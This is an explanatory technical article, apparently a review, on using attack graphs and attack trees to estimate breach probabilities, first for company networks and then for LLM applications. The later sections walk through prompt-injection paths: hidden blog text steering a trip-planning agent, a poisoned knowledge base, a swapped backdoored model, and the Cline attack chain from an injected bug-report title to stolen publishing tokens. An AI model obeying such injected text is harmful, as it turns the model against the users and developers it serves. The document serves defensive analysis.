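Suppose the company has no workstations. An attacker must exploit the Apache flaw and then the MySQL flaw, and reaches the database with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Now suppose the company patches the web server but connects the database directly to the internet. The network has one flaw instead of two, but the probability rises to 0.6. The MySQL flaw has the same severity score of 8.5 in both cases.

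The pattern also appears in larger networks. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin, studies the cyberattack that caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015. It reconstructs a power company's control network and estimates the expected impact of an attack on each device by combining the harm scores of the device's software with the chance that the attacker reaches the device. An engineering workstation with 170 known flaws scored 9.5, while a database server with 34 scored 47.2, mainly because the server was closer to the attacker's entry point and more attack steps ran through it.

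The ranking changed again when they considered one particular goal. They made each device perfectly secure in turn and measured how much this reduced the expected impact of an attack that reached its final target. Securing the database server or the engineering workstation made no difference, because neither lay on a path to that target. The biggest reduction came from securing a control interface with 48 flaws, near the start of the attack. Patching the device with the most flaws first would have fixed 170 flaws without making the target any safer.

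### Two routes that share a web server

An analyst can draw the graph correctly and still get the probabilities wrong. Suppose that a database has two flaws, and that an attacker can reach either of them only from the web server. Every step succeeds with probability 0.5. There are two routes to the database, each with two steps, so each succeeds with probability 0.25. Here are three ways to combine them:

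| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the routes | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Treat the routes as independent | 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| Count the web server once | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) | 0.375 |

The third is correct because both routes fail if the attack on the web server fails. Treating the routes as independent in effect gives the attacker a second chance at the web server.

The error from treating routes as independent grows with the number of routes that share a step. Homer and colleagues give an example with one shared step followed by five alternatives, where every step has probability 0.5. The correct probability is 0.48, but the formula for independent routes gives 0.76. In the NIST company network, treating the web server route and the workstation route as independent would put the risk to the database at 0.51 instead of 0.47, because both routes end with the same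 MySQL flaw.

Homer and colleagues correct this by finding the conditions that routes share and working through each case separately. In the example, both routes fail with probability 0.25 if the attacker controls the web server, and with certainty if not. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, which leaves 0.375 for success. The general formula, for attack steps A₁ to Aₙ that are independent once the state of the shared conditions D is known, is:

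P(all n steps fail) = Σ P(D) × P(A₁ fails given D) × … × P(Aₙ fails given D)

The sum runs over every possible state of the shared conditions. One shared condition has two states, ten have 1,024 and 30 have more than a billion, so the calculation can become very slow.

A Bayesian attack graph is a standard form of the same idea, in which each node has a table of its probabilities for every state of the nodes that lead to it. Because the tables together define the probability of every combination of events, the analyst can also work backwards from evidence. If the company in the NIST example discovers that an attacker has taken over its database, the probability that a workstation is compromised rises from 0.74 to 0.95, while the probability for the web server rises only from 0.20 to 0.26. Investigators should therefore check the workstations first.

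### Routes that run in circles

Ordinary Bayesian networks do not allow cycles, but attack graphs of company networks often contain them. In the NIST example, an attacker on the web server can infect a workstation that visits the company's site, and an attacker on a workstation can attack the web server. A program that doesn't account for this cycle would increase the web server's estimated risk because of a risk to the workstation that came from the web server itself.

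In an example network of two machines, an attacker can break into each machine directly with probability 0.5 and can move from either one to the other with probability 0.5. The attacker can reach the first machine directly or through the second, so its risk is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625. A program that repeatedly recalculates each machine's risk from the other's converges to 0.667.

Deleting one of the links would break the cycle but could also delete a real route. Matthews, Mace and colleagues point out in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) that the attacker can enter the cycle in this company network from either side. Any link the analyst removes might be one that an attacker needs to reach a machine for the first time. Homer and colleagues instead keep all the links and count only the paths that never visit the same node twice.

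### What the exact answer costs

Calculating the probabilities takes much longer than generating the graph. Singhal and Ou cite work that generated graphs for tens of thousands of machines within a minute by grouping machines that can all reach one another. When Homer and colleagues calculated the probabilities for networks with 100 groups of similar machines in each subnet, it took 1 minute 38 seconds if the deepest target was one subnet away and 46 minutes 36 seconds if it was three away. In the worst case, the calculation time grows exponentially.

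A table of every combination of events is impractical even for small networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that the table for a 40-node graph would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Their method, the junction tree, groups related nodes and passes results between the groups. On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two links into each node, it took less than a second, whereas an older exact method took almost 1,000 seconds. The junction tree still slows down badly on large, densely connected graphs.

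The alternative is to accept a small error. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) tested a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, with a typical error below 0.03. Matthews and colleagues handled graphs of 15,000 nodes, enough for about 750 machines with five flaws each, in at most about two and a half hours. On graphs small enough to solve exactly, their method was off by 0.011 on average. Errors this small hardly matter if the analyst only wants to rank fixes, and the uncertainty in the probabilities that go into the graph is much larger.

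### Severity scores are not probabilities

A CVSS complexity rating of "high" means that an attack is difficult, and somebody has to decide what likelihood of success to assign to it. NIST's project page *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016, updated 2025) incorrectly describes CVSS as giving the likelihood that a single attack step succeeds. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use the scores for lack of anything better.

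Matthews and colleagues turn high, medium and low complexity into 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71, while Singhal and Ou use 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Switching from Singhal and Ou's numbers to those of Matthews and colleagues changes the risk to the NIST database only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44. However, it raises the risk that remains after patching the workstations from 0.12 to 0.21. Patching the workstations is still better than patching the web server, but an administrator who relied on the 0.12 would have underestimated the remaining risk by almost half.

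The estimates of human behaviour can change the ranking of the fixes. If employees open a malicious page with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, the risk to the database falls to 0.16. Patching the web server would then reduce it to 0.05, while patching the workstations would reduce it only to 0.12. The ranking switches when the probability of opening a malicious page is about 0.22, so which machines to patch first depends on an administrator's answer to one survey question.

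Homer and colleagues ran into this problem when they scanned their own department's computers at Kansas State University. They assumed a probability of 0.8 that someone would open a vulnerable program on a server. Their model rated the servers as high risk, but the system administrator declined to act because people rarely used those programs on servers.

### Flaws that call for the same skill

The same scan exposed a dependence between flaws in a single program, which the graph did not show. One server had 67 flaws in four programs, 62 of them in the Firefox browser. Another had four flaws in two programs. The model gave the first server a risk of 0.99 and the second 0.89, which seemed too close. The administrator explained that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than ten flaws in ten programs. An attacker who doesn't know how to attack Firefox gains little from one more flaw in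 it.

The attacker's skill affects the chance of exploiting every flaw, so treating the flaws as independent overstates the risk when they offer alternative routes and understates it when an attacker must exploit the same flaw on two machines in a row. If each exploit has a probability of 0.6, assuming independence gives 0.36 for both, but someone who has succeeded once will almost certainly succeed again, so the true figure is close to 0.6. Homer and colleagues added a node for each program to represent whether the attacker can exploit it. The probabilities for the two servers were then 0.98 and 0.73.

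The 2026 paper on the Ukrainian network makes both assumptions that this correction removes. Herttuainen and colleagues combine all the flaws in a piece of software as if each gave the attacker an independent chance. With ten flaws at 0.3 each, that formula gives 0.97. For its part of the study, Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to find the most promising sequences of attack steps. The best sequence used one flaw on one device three times, to get past a protection, gain privileges and run commands. Its calculated probability was 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.457. If an attacker who can do the first of these can also do the other two, the correct probability is 0.77.

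### Missing flaws and outdated maps

An attack graph contains only the flaws that someone has found and entered. Muñoz-González and colleagues list the usual exclusions in this literature, including flaws that nobody has yet reported, attacks by insiders, and attacks that trick people. Leaving out attacks that trick people is a choice, since an attack graph can represent them, as the NIST example does by including employees who open malicious pages.

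A map of the Ukrainian network drawn at the time could have missed the flaw in the agents' best sequence. That flaw has a catalogue number from 2016, so no scan in December 2015 could have matched it to a catalogue entry. Herttuainen and colleagues conclude that their two methods produced the same attack routes as the official record. But the recorded attack began with deceptive emails, went on to servers holding employees' credentials and used a badly configured firewall. The researchers also had to guess the network's layout and restricted the agents to techniques associated with the group blamed for the attack. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either method could have predicted the attack.

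Scores also go out of date. When the same researchers replaced the CVSS figures with a rating that reflects which flaws attackers currently exploit, the score of one network switch rose from 0.9 to 7.3, while the database server's score hardly changed.

The network also changes. If a company patches a flaw, the analyst can set its probability to zero, but a new machine or a newly discovered flaw requires a new graph. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, describes one tool, Malcoda, that collects the data automatically from a company's security products. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead gives each system in its graph a number of undiscovered flaws, a backlog of known flaws that nobody has fixed, and a limited capacity for fixing them. If AI tools find flaws faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows even though the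 software has not become any worse. The graph's links also include shared logins and administrators' rights, which a map of network connections would miss.

### What a more capable attacker changes

The probabilities in an attack graph depend on the attacker as well as on the network. If a path has four steps and each succeeds with probability 0.2, the attacker completes it with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. A better attacker who succeeds at each step with probability 0.4 completes it with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, which is sixteen times higher even though the network has no new vulnerabilities. On a one-step path, the probability would only double. Greater skill therefore raises risk proportionally more on the long paths that analysts tend to dismiss as unlikely.

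It can also make a good fix nearly useless. Suppose an attacker can exploit each of the three flaws in the NIST network with probability 0.9, while the employees behave as before. The risk to the database rises from 0.47 to 0.87. Patching the workstations would have reduced the original risk to 0.12, but it reduces the new one only to 0.81, because the web server is no longer much of an obstacle. Patching the database still reduces the risk to zero. A cut that breaks every path in the graph works however skilled the attacker is, as long as the graph includes every path through the real network.

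Not knowing how capable the attacker is also raises the estimated risk. If half of all attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.4, the average chance of completing four steps is 0.0136. An analyst who used the average of 0.3 for every step would get 0.0081. The steps depend on one another because success at the first makes it more likely that the attacker is one of the more capable ones. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence with a node for the attacker's capability that affects every step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such networks for its attack scenarios because they make the dependencies between steps explicit.

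The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the network were a single chain of equally difficult, independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 0.63 to 0.91, and the chance of completing all 32 from less than one in a million to about one in 20. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these are not forecasts, but they show how a moderate gain at each step can make a long attack path practical.

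In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole path. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, completed it in one of ten attempts after evaluators had given it access to the network.

That network was deliberately vulnerable, with a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both of the OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded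 by urging organisations to review their risk assessments. For an attack graph, that means revising the probabilities on the known paths and searching for paths that nobody has drawn, since the models broke in without a planted route.

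## Attack graphs and trees for LLM applications

An application built on a language model has machines, software and logins like any company network, plus the model itself, which attackers can influence with ordinary sentences. Security teams often have to assess such an application before it exists, when there is nothing to scan. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi propose attack–defence trees for that stage. These are attack trees that also show safeguards, each next to the step it makes harder.

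### A healthcare assistant

Their example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It has five parts:

- a web application, where users log in and type;
- a healthcare platform, which holds the patients' records;
- an orchestrator, which plans tasks, calls tools and keeps intermediate results;
- outside resources, such as translators and medical knowledge bases;
- the language model, which writes the answers.

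An attacker may want to interfere with medical treatment, leak patient records, or block access to them. Each goal has its own attack tree. The tree for interfering with treatment has five branches: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and intercepting traffic between the user and the web application.

On the prompt injection branch, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model. They can do this in any one of five ways: by stealing a clinician's login, infecting a clinician's computer, being a malicious authorised user, stealing an access key, or intercepting traffic. They can then type instructions to the model directly or hide them in a translation or a knowledge-base entry.

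Conventional, model-level and prompt-level threats can therefore belong to the same attack. Here, a stolen login, which is a conventional threat, leads to an injected prompt. On the model-tampering branch, an attacker can gain access to the model's files through badly protected storage. If nothing checks that the files are genuine, the attacker can replace the model with one that behaves normally except in certain clinical situations.

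### How the tree combines scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step with the exploitability part of CVSS, the industry standard for rating flaws:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the attack gets harder. An attack that works over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither an account nor a user's help scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum. The assistant has no catalogued flaws of its own, so each step is scored using the ratings of published flaws that resemble it.

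An OR node takes the highest score among its options, because the attacker can choose the easiest. An AND node takes the lowest, because the attacker must complete every step, including the hardest. On the prompt injection branch, infecting a computer scores 3.89, stealing a login and being a malicious user each score 2.84, intercepting traffic scores 2.22, and stealing a key scores 2.07. The highest of these is 3.89, and the injection itself also scores 3.89, so the branch scores 3.89.

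Harm is added to the score only at the root, so that damage is not counted twice when several paths share a step. Serious harm to the correctness of treatment adds 3.60, for a total of 7.5 out of 10. Thirteen of the 15 branches in the three trees have this total. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose serious attacks that are easy to launch over the network, and that CVSS has few settings to distinguish them. They use the scores mainly to compare safeguards.

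The tree also accounts for one step making the next easier or harder, but its rule for this has a flaw. The injection's complexity is low if most of its preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise. Four of the five are low. If an analyst added three more ways to reach the prompt, all with high complexity, there would be four of each. A tie counts as high, so the branch's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22 even though the attacker had gained options. The paper calls this treatment of ties conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk.

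### Which safeguards come out best

The table shows the prompt injection branch under four sets of safeguards. Costs are ranks from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Safeguards | Reaching the prompt | Injection | Whole branch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| Accept only approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Prompt guardrails | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
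| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Accepting only approved devices helps little, because the attacker can steal a login instead. Prompt guardrails, which clean up the input and separate instructions from data, help more at the same cost or less. Hardening all five preconditions gives the lowest score, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions does not reduce it further. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this finding useful because it can help a team avoid paying twice for the same protection, but they still recommend human approval as a last resort.

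The ranking depends on where the tree puts hidden instructions. The tree places both kinds of injection behind the same five preconditions, but an attacker who poisons a knowledge base does not need a clinician's login. If hidden instructions had their own route, and planting the text were as easy as the injection itself, that route would still score 3.89 after the team had hardened all five preconditions. Prompt guardrails would then be the better choice, with a score of 2.22.

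Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks, so the scores show how the safeguards compare under their assumptions, not how well they work.

### ATAG and the trip planner

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, the program that generated the company network's attack graph. It adds facts about which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass work to which others, which agents can reach the internet, and which model each agent runs on and which guardrails that agent lacks.

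Facts about the models' weaknesses come from a database that the researchers started because language models had no equivalent of the public catalogue of software flaws. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record names the attack, the model, the tools the model can use and, if known, the success rate. One record gives a 64% success rate for an attack on Llama 3 8B that plants a malicious file in the model's knowledge base.

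One of their two test applications plans trips with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack goes like this:

1. A traveller asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker inserts a sentence into the request telling the planner to prefer a certain travel blog.
2. The city selection agent does not filter its input and passes the sentence on.
3. The travel research agent opens the blog, where invisible text praises a bar and gives its coordinates.
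4. The itinerary agent sends the traveller to the bar.

MulVAL derives this path from three rules, one per agent. The rule for the research agent, simplified, is:

`overreaches(Agent) :- injected(Previous), passesWork(Previous, Agent), weakModel(Agent), usesInternet(Agent)`

The research agent can overreach if it uses the internet, its model has the relevant weakness, it receives work from the preceding agent, and the attacker has injected that agent. This result is then one of the preconditions in the rule for the itinerary agent.

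The graph treats a guardrail as either present or missing. If the developer adds an input filter to the city selection agent, the whole path disappears from the graph, even if the filter catches only half the attacks. The graph also leaves out a shorter route. The research agent reads the open web, so an attacker could plant text on a page that turns up in its searches. *Breaking Agent Backbones* tests such an attack, in which a malicious travel site gets a planner to put a phishing link in the itinerary.

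ATAG scores a path by multiplying the scores of each step's preconditions, and where several steps lead to the same goal, it takes the highest result. The multiplication can count one step several times. In the other test application, which answers email, the rules for leaking private mail involve six attack steps. One is an injection at the agent that coordinates the others, and because several later steps depend on it, its probability enters the product four times. The attack on the agent that fetches mail enters twice. If every step had a success rate of 0.5, ATAG's score would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Counting each step once gives 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, sixteen times higher.

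Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks on their own applications, and the graphs contain every step. But they wrote the rules to describe these attacks, so the match shows that the format can represent such attacks but doesn't show that it can predict new ones. They report no score for either path, and the database has no success rate for one of the attacks they used.

### The minimum or the product

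In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues test one model call at a time. They describe each call with a "threat snapshot", which records what the agent is doing, the model's full input at that moment, where the attacker's text goes, and how to score the output from 0 to 1. They model longer attacks as chains of snapshots. In one example, a research agent writes reports from web pages and a trading agent buys and sells based on them. In the first snapshot, the attacker tries to get chosen text into the report, and in the second, to get the trading agent to act on it. The chain's score is the lower of the two snapshot scores.

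Suppose the three steps of the trip-planner attack score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The attacker's chance of success is the minimum, 0.5, if every attempt that gets past the hardest step also gets past the others. It is the product, 0.24, if the steps are independent or if each score is the success rate among attempts that got through the earlier steps.

The two rules also give different advice about safeguards:

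| Change | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Reduce the easiest step from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Reduce the hardest step from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Add a fourth step that succeeds 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Under the minimum rule, making an easy step as hard as the hardest one does not improve the score, which is why human approval made no difference to the healthcare assistant's score. If the steps can fail separately, a second safeguard does reduce the risk, but a team that relied on the minimum rule might leave it out.

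The product rule may be better for the chains in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. In another example from the paper, an attacker leads a chatbot towards harmful content over three turns. The later snapshots include the replies the model would have given if the attack had worked up to that point, so their scores already assume that the earlier steps succeeded, as the chain rule requires. Rates from separate tests may not meet this requirement. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that, for chains of reasoning, a rate averaged over standalone inputs need not hold for inputs produced by earlier steps. *SynChain* (2026) found that attacks on computer-use agents succeeded far less often once the chain had more than three steps. The product rule predicts such a fall, while the minimum rule predicts it only if an added step is harder than all the earlier ones.

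Multiplying the CVSS scores of an attack's steps makes no sense, because the scores are not probabilities. The product of 3.89, 2.84 and 2.22 is about 24.5, far above the maximum of 3.89. The minimum of the three scores, 2.22, means only that the attack is as easy as its hardest step.

### Success depends on the wording

Attacks on language models are less reliable than exploits for known web server flaws, which usually work on other copies of the same version. An attack may work in one wording and fail in another, and the same wording may work only some of the time. Bazinska and colleagues collected 194,331 different attacks from volunteers playing a hacking game, and about 6% succeeded. They kept the 210 best for their benchmark and ran each one five times against every relevant snapshot, because a model's answers vary. These attacks averaged a score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the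 weaker attacks they released publicly.

The probability assigned to "the model obeys a hidden instruction" therefore depends on whose instructions the analyst means. If each step in a three-step chain succeeds at the weaker rate, the product is 0.18³, about 0.006. At the stronger rate it is 0.56³, about 0.18, which is thirty times higher. The minimum of the three probabilities differs only by a factor of three. The rate for the strongest attacks is the better estimate for a determined attacker, and even that may be too low because people keep finding new wordings.

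Rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers can compare attack success rates only if they define what they are estimating and measure it validly. ATAG's database takes its rates from several sources, so before multiplying two of them, an analyst would have to check that both give the success rate of a single attempt by a similar attacker. The healthcare tree doesn't use measured rates, and it accounts for an attack's wording only by rating the attack's complexity as high or low.

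### One model in several places

All the agents in ATAG's test applications run on GPT-4o-mini, so an attacker's wording that works on one may well work on the next. Suppose that each of three agents obeys the same half of the attacker's wordings 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each agent then obeys 50% of all attempts. Multiplying the three agents' probabilities gives 0.125 and taking their minimum gives 0.5, but the true chance that all three obey is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365.

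Homer and colleagues solved the same problem for company networks by adding a node for whether the attacker can exploit a given program. An analyst could similarly add a node for whether a wording works on a given model. ATAG records which model each agent uses, but its path scores don't account for agents that share a model. The healthcare tree has no node for this either, although taking the minimum at AND nodes covers the worst case.

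Running the agents on different models might weaken the link. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that success rates hardly differed between GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, but varied much more between types of attack. It attributes this to missing checks between agents and concludes that changing the model makes no difference. However, that conclusion rests on a formula that omits the model, even though the model writes the messages the checks would inspect. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, the choice of model mattered a great deal, with Grok 4 scoring 0.20 and Qwen3 32B scoring 0.59 on the same attacks. Neither result shows whether the same wordings work against different models.

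### Links that no configuration file records

In a company network, an attacker can move from one machine to another only if some setting allows the connection, and a program can read those settings. The trip planner's settings show that the research agent may use the internet, but not that a particular blog will determine where the traveller goes. A sentence in the request created that link.

*AgentFlow* (2026) reads an agent program's source code and maps which prompts, models, tools and memory each agent uses and how data passes between agents. This shows only the links that the developer wrote. To find the others, *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) adds information from the agents' messages to a record of files, processes and network connections. The messages exist only once the system is running, so this helps more with detecting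 an attack than with predicting one.

An analyst could instead assume that any text an agent reads can make it use any of its tools, but this produces far too many paths. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) lists more sequences of tool calls than are likely to occur, then has a language model discard those that no realistic task would involve. This filter may also discard usable attack paths, since an attacker's instructions need not resemble a realistic task.

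Nagaraja and Bahsi add such links by hand, with branches for poisoned memory and knowledge bases. In ATAG, someone has to write a rule for each kind of attack. Threat snapshots assume that the attacker's text has already reached the model, and Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document.

### Testing the predicted paths

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test so far of whether a graph can predict attacks. Its program builds a graph from an agent's code, marks suspected weaknesses and existing guardrails, and searches for paths to sensitive operations, such as running commands, from places where an attacker can enter text. A language model then writes an attack for each path and hides it in an ordinary-looking task of up to five turns. The program runs the attack on the agent and checks whether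 the result matches what the path predicted.

For five widely used coding agents, the graphs gave 70 paths, and the tests confirmed 44 of them (63%) as vulnerabilities. The share ranged from 8 of 19 for Aider to all 12 for Goose. In a separate test on the agent OpenClaw, the program found 15 of 20 known flaws and raised no false alarms. Without the graph, the same language model found at most two.

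In MetaGPT and Cline, the average confirmed path contained about one weakness, so those results are little evidence of how weaknesses compound. Goose's paths contained nearly four on average. If each weakness had worked independently 80% of the time, a typical Goose path would have succeeded about 43% of the time, so 12 successes out of 12 would have been very unlikely. Either the weaknesses were almost certain to work, or they depended on one another, or the attacks did not need all of them.

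Lv and colleagues ranked attack paths by the severity of their weaknesses minus a penalty for length, then tested all of them regardless of rank. They did not estimate how often each attack would succeed. A path without a confirmed vulnerability may still be unsafe, because a differently worded attack might have worked.

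## The February 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline

Researchers devised the attacks on the healthcare assistant and the trip planner. In February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations. Most of the evidence suggests that the attack began with a bug report.

### From a bug report to a release

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which a bot running on Anthropic's model Claude read and responded to each new report. Another workflow built and published a test version of Cline every night. This workflow had access to publishing tokens, which are credentials for uploading new versions to the sites that distribute Cline,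 including npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an outsider could get from the first workflow to the second. Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. However, staff deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed valid.

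At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. According to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the company published a corrected version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as obsolete at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads.

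### The weaknesses scored one at a time

A component assessment in December 2025 might have looked like the table below. The scores are illustrative and rate, from 1 to 5, the harm each weakness could do while every other part of the system works as intended.

| Component | Weakness | Harm it could do alone | Likelihood | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anyone with an account can start the bot | A higher bill for the model | 5 | 1 | 5 |
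| Model | It reads strangers' text and may obey it | Wrong replies to bug reports | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Bot's tools | They can run any program | Damage to a temporary machine | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cache | Workflows share stored files | A failed nightly build | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Publishing token | The nightly token can also publish the main version | A release that nobody approved | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Revocation | Staff may miss a token when replacing them | An unused token stays valid | 2 | 1 | 2 |

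No row scores more than 5 out of 25. Another analyst might choose different numbers, especially for the token, whose theft would do the most harm. Raising its likelihood from 1 to 3 would give it a score of 15. But the analyst would need a reason to think an outsider could get the token, and that reason comes from how the other weaknesses connect.

### The path from the bot to the token

The next table shows the path Khan described, with the last step as it happened on 17 February. Each step after the first needs something the attacker gained in the step before.

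| Step | Gained in the previous step | Supplied by Cline's set-up | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File a bug report with an instruction in its title | – | Anyone can start the bot | Text in front of the model |
| 2. The model obeys and runs the attacker's program | Text in front of the model | The bot may run programs | Control of the bot's machine |
| 3. The program plants files in the cache | Control of the bot's machine | The bot and the nightly release share a cache | False files where the release looks for its own |
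| 4. The nightly release loads the files | False files in the cache | The release has publishing tokens | Copies of the tokens |
| 5. The attacker publishes a version of Cline | A copied token | The token covers the main version and is still valid | An unauthorised release |

In the promptware kill chain, the attacker's move from the bot to the release process is called lateral movement. Khan tested the second step on a copy of Cline's project, and Claude followed the instruction every time. Only the first two steps involve a language model. The remaining steps are an ordinary attack on software infrastructure, which previously required the attacker to contribute code or take over a developer's account.

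### Why a component list would omit the shared cache

A cache stores files from one job so that later jobs can start faster. Cline had restricted the bot's GitHub permissions so that it could read the project's code and respond to reports, but not change the code. A reviewer who checked those permissions could reasonably have concluded that the bot could not affect a release.

The bot's permissions did not restrict its access to the cache. GitHub explains in a later proposal that every workflow automatically receives a cache credential, whatever permissions the developer sets. The bot could therefore write to the cache even though its configuration did not mention one. The nightly release's configuration did mention a cache, which it used to save time. Someone who reviewed the two workflows separately would have seen an ordinary use of a cache in the release and no sign of one in the bot.

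An analyst using STRIDE per element would have listed tampering as a threat to the cache if the cache was on the diagram. To find the attack path, the analyst would also have had to draw a data flow from the bot to the cache, and nothing in Cline's own files indicated that flow.

The restricted permissions made the attack harder. No workflow can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the bot lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub removes old entries when a cache exceeds its size limit. It did so only once every 24 hours until 20 November 2025, when it began removing them immediately. Khan explains that an attacker could then push out the genuine entries and replace them within minutes. GitHub's change, made a month before Cline added the bot, made the link between the bot and the release much easier to exploit.

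Researchers who look for this kind of attack may also leave out the cache. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a workflow that labels bug reports for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The paper traces how a stranger's text reaches the model and how the model's answer reaches later steps, but it excludes conventional cache attacks and escapes from an agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent runs.

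Six months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reported an attack that started from the same workflow. Worty and Madder injected a prompt, escaped the sandbox, planted files in the cache and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as Codex on npm.

### Which single change would have broken the path

The attack path has no alternative branches, so removing any one precondition breaks it and the minimum cut is a single fix. The table compares four candidate fixes.

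| Change | First step that fails | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | 3 | Run programs on the bot's machine |
| A bot that can only read and reply | 2 | Cause wrong replies to bug reports |
| A nightly token that covers only nightly versions | 5 | Publish a malicious nightly version |
| Complete revocation on 9 February | 5, from that date | Publish any version before that date |

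Cline stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows on 9 February. Khan had recommended this for any workflow with access to production credentials, since the only downside is a few extra minutes of build time. With this change in place before the attack, an attacker who controlled the bot's machine could still have stolen the Claude API key, but not the publishing tokens.

GitHub has since made a similar protection the default. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can start may read the project's shared cache but not write to it. This would have stopped Cline's bot from planting the files. Scheduled workflows can still write to the cache, and one developer warned in a comment on GitHub's earlier proposal that a compromised nightly build could therefore plant files for a release build. Developers can now prevent this by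 setting cache access for each workflow or job.

Khan advised Cline to remove the bot's ability to run programs or edit files. Without those abilities, the model might still have obeyed a stranger, but it could have done little beyond giving a wrong reply. The developer has to remove the right permissions, since the bot's GitHub permissions were already narrow but did not restrict its access to the cache. Removing a tool is also safer than confining it. Worty and Madder, for example, escaped the sandbox in which OpenAI ran its labelling agent.

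Cline could also have restricted who could start the bot, but then the bot could not have sorted reports from strangers, which was its purpose. Few developers have the option to set such a restriction. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made components for adding AI to workflows, and only 21 had an explicit setting for who may use them.

Cline's nightly token could also publish the main version, because both versions used the same npm package name and npm limits this kind of token by package. Khan recommended a separate package for nightly versions, with its own token.

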